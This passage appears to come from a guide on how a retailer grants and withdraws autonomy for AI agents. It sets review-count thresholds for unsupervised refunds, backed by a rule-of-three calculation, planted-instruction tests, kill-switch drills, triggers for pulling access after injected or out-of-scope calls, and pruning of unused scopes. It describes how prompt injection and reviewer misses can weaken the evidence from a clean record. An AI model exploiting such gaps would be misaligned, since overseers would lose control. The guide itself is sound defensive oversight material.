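The retailer lets the support agent issue refunds of up to £100 by itself when all of these conditions hold:

- Staff have reviewed 3,000 consecutive refund proposals, with the same model and instructions, and found no violation (a proposal they would not have approved).
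- The agent and its controls have stopped every planted instruction in the latest exercise.
- Staff have cut off the agent's access to every system within five minutes in the latest drill.
- Osei and the finance manager have both agreed in writing.

The figure of 3,000 comes from the rate of violations that the retailer can tolerate. If each proposal has the same independent chance $p$ of being a violation, the chance of finding none in $n$ proposals is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

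$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 reviews that found no wrong refunds, the true error rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. At 60 refunds a day, that would mean a wrong refund roughly every 17 days. If each one cost the full £100, the average loss would be £6 a day, which the retailer accepts.

Reviewing 3,000 proposals takes 50 days at 60 a day, and about 100 hours of work at two minutes each. Staff would have to do some of this work anyway, because they must approve the refunds at this stage.

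A clean record is weaker evidence if reviewers miss violations. If they notice only 80% of them, the limit rises to about 1 in 800. The calculation also assumes that future refunds resemble past ones. An attacker who hasn't yet tried anything leaves no trace in the record, which is why the retailer also requires tests with planted instructions. 3,000 good refund decisions are little evidence about whether the agent can safely change delivery addresses.

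Some actions happen too rarely to build a long enough record in a reasonable time. The marketing agent sends about six campaigns a day, so 3,000 reviews would take 500 days, and a single mistake could reach 80,000 people. Falk should keep approving each campaign, however good the agent's record looks.

The retailer also sets conditions for reducing access:

| Event | What happens to the agent's access |
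|---|---|
| Staff confirm an off-task action that reached a customer or moved money | It goes back one stage that day, and the count of clean reviews restarts after the repair |
| Staff confirm an injected call or an impostor call | All access stops until staff have fixed the cause |
| An out-of-scope call succeeds | All access stops until staff have closed the gap |
| The model or its instructions change | It goes back one stage until staff have reviewed 300 actions without a violation, which rules out rates above about 1% |

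Osei may be reluctant to report a small mistake if it means weeks of extra approvals. The finance manager should therefore also check a sample of refunds, and nobody should hold a return to extra approvals against the agent's owner.

### Removing unused scopes

An agent can also lose access simply because it no longer needs it. Every three months, the owner compares the scopes in the register with the calls in the account logs. For example, if the support agent hasn't added an internal note in 90 days, Osei removes the scope for adding notes, which also stops ticket content from reaching the other agents through those notes.

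The retailer also removes seasonal scopes, such as one for extending the returns period at Christmas, but records their settings so that the owner can restore them in a few minutes. After each removal, someone repeats the pre-launch check to confirm that the system refuses the operation.
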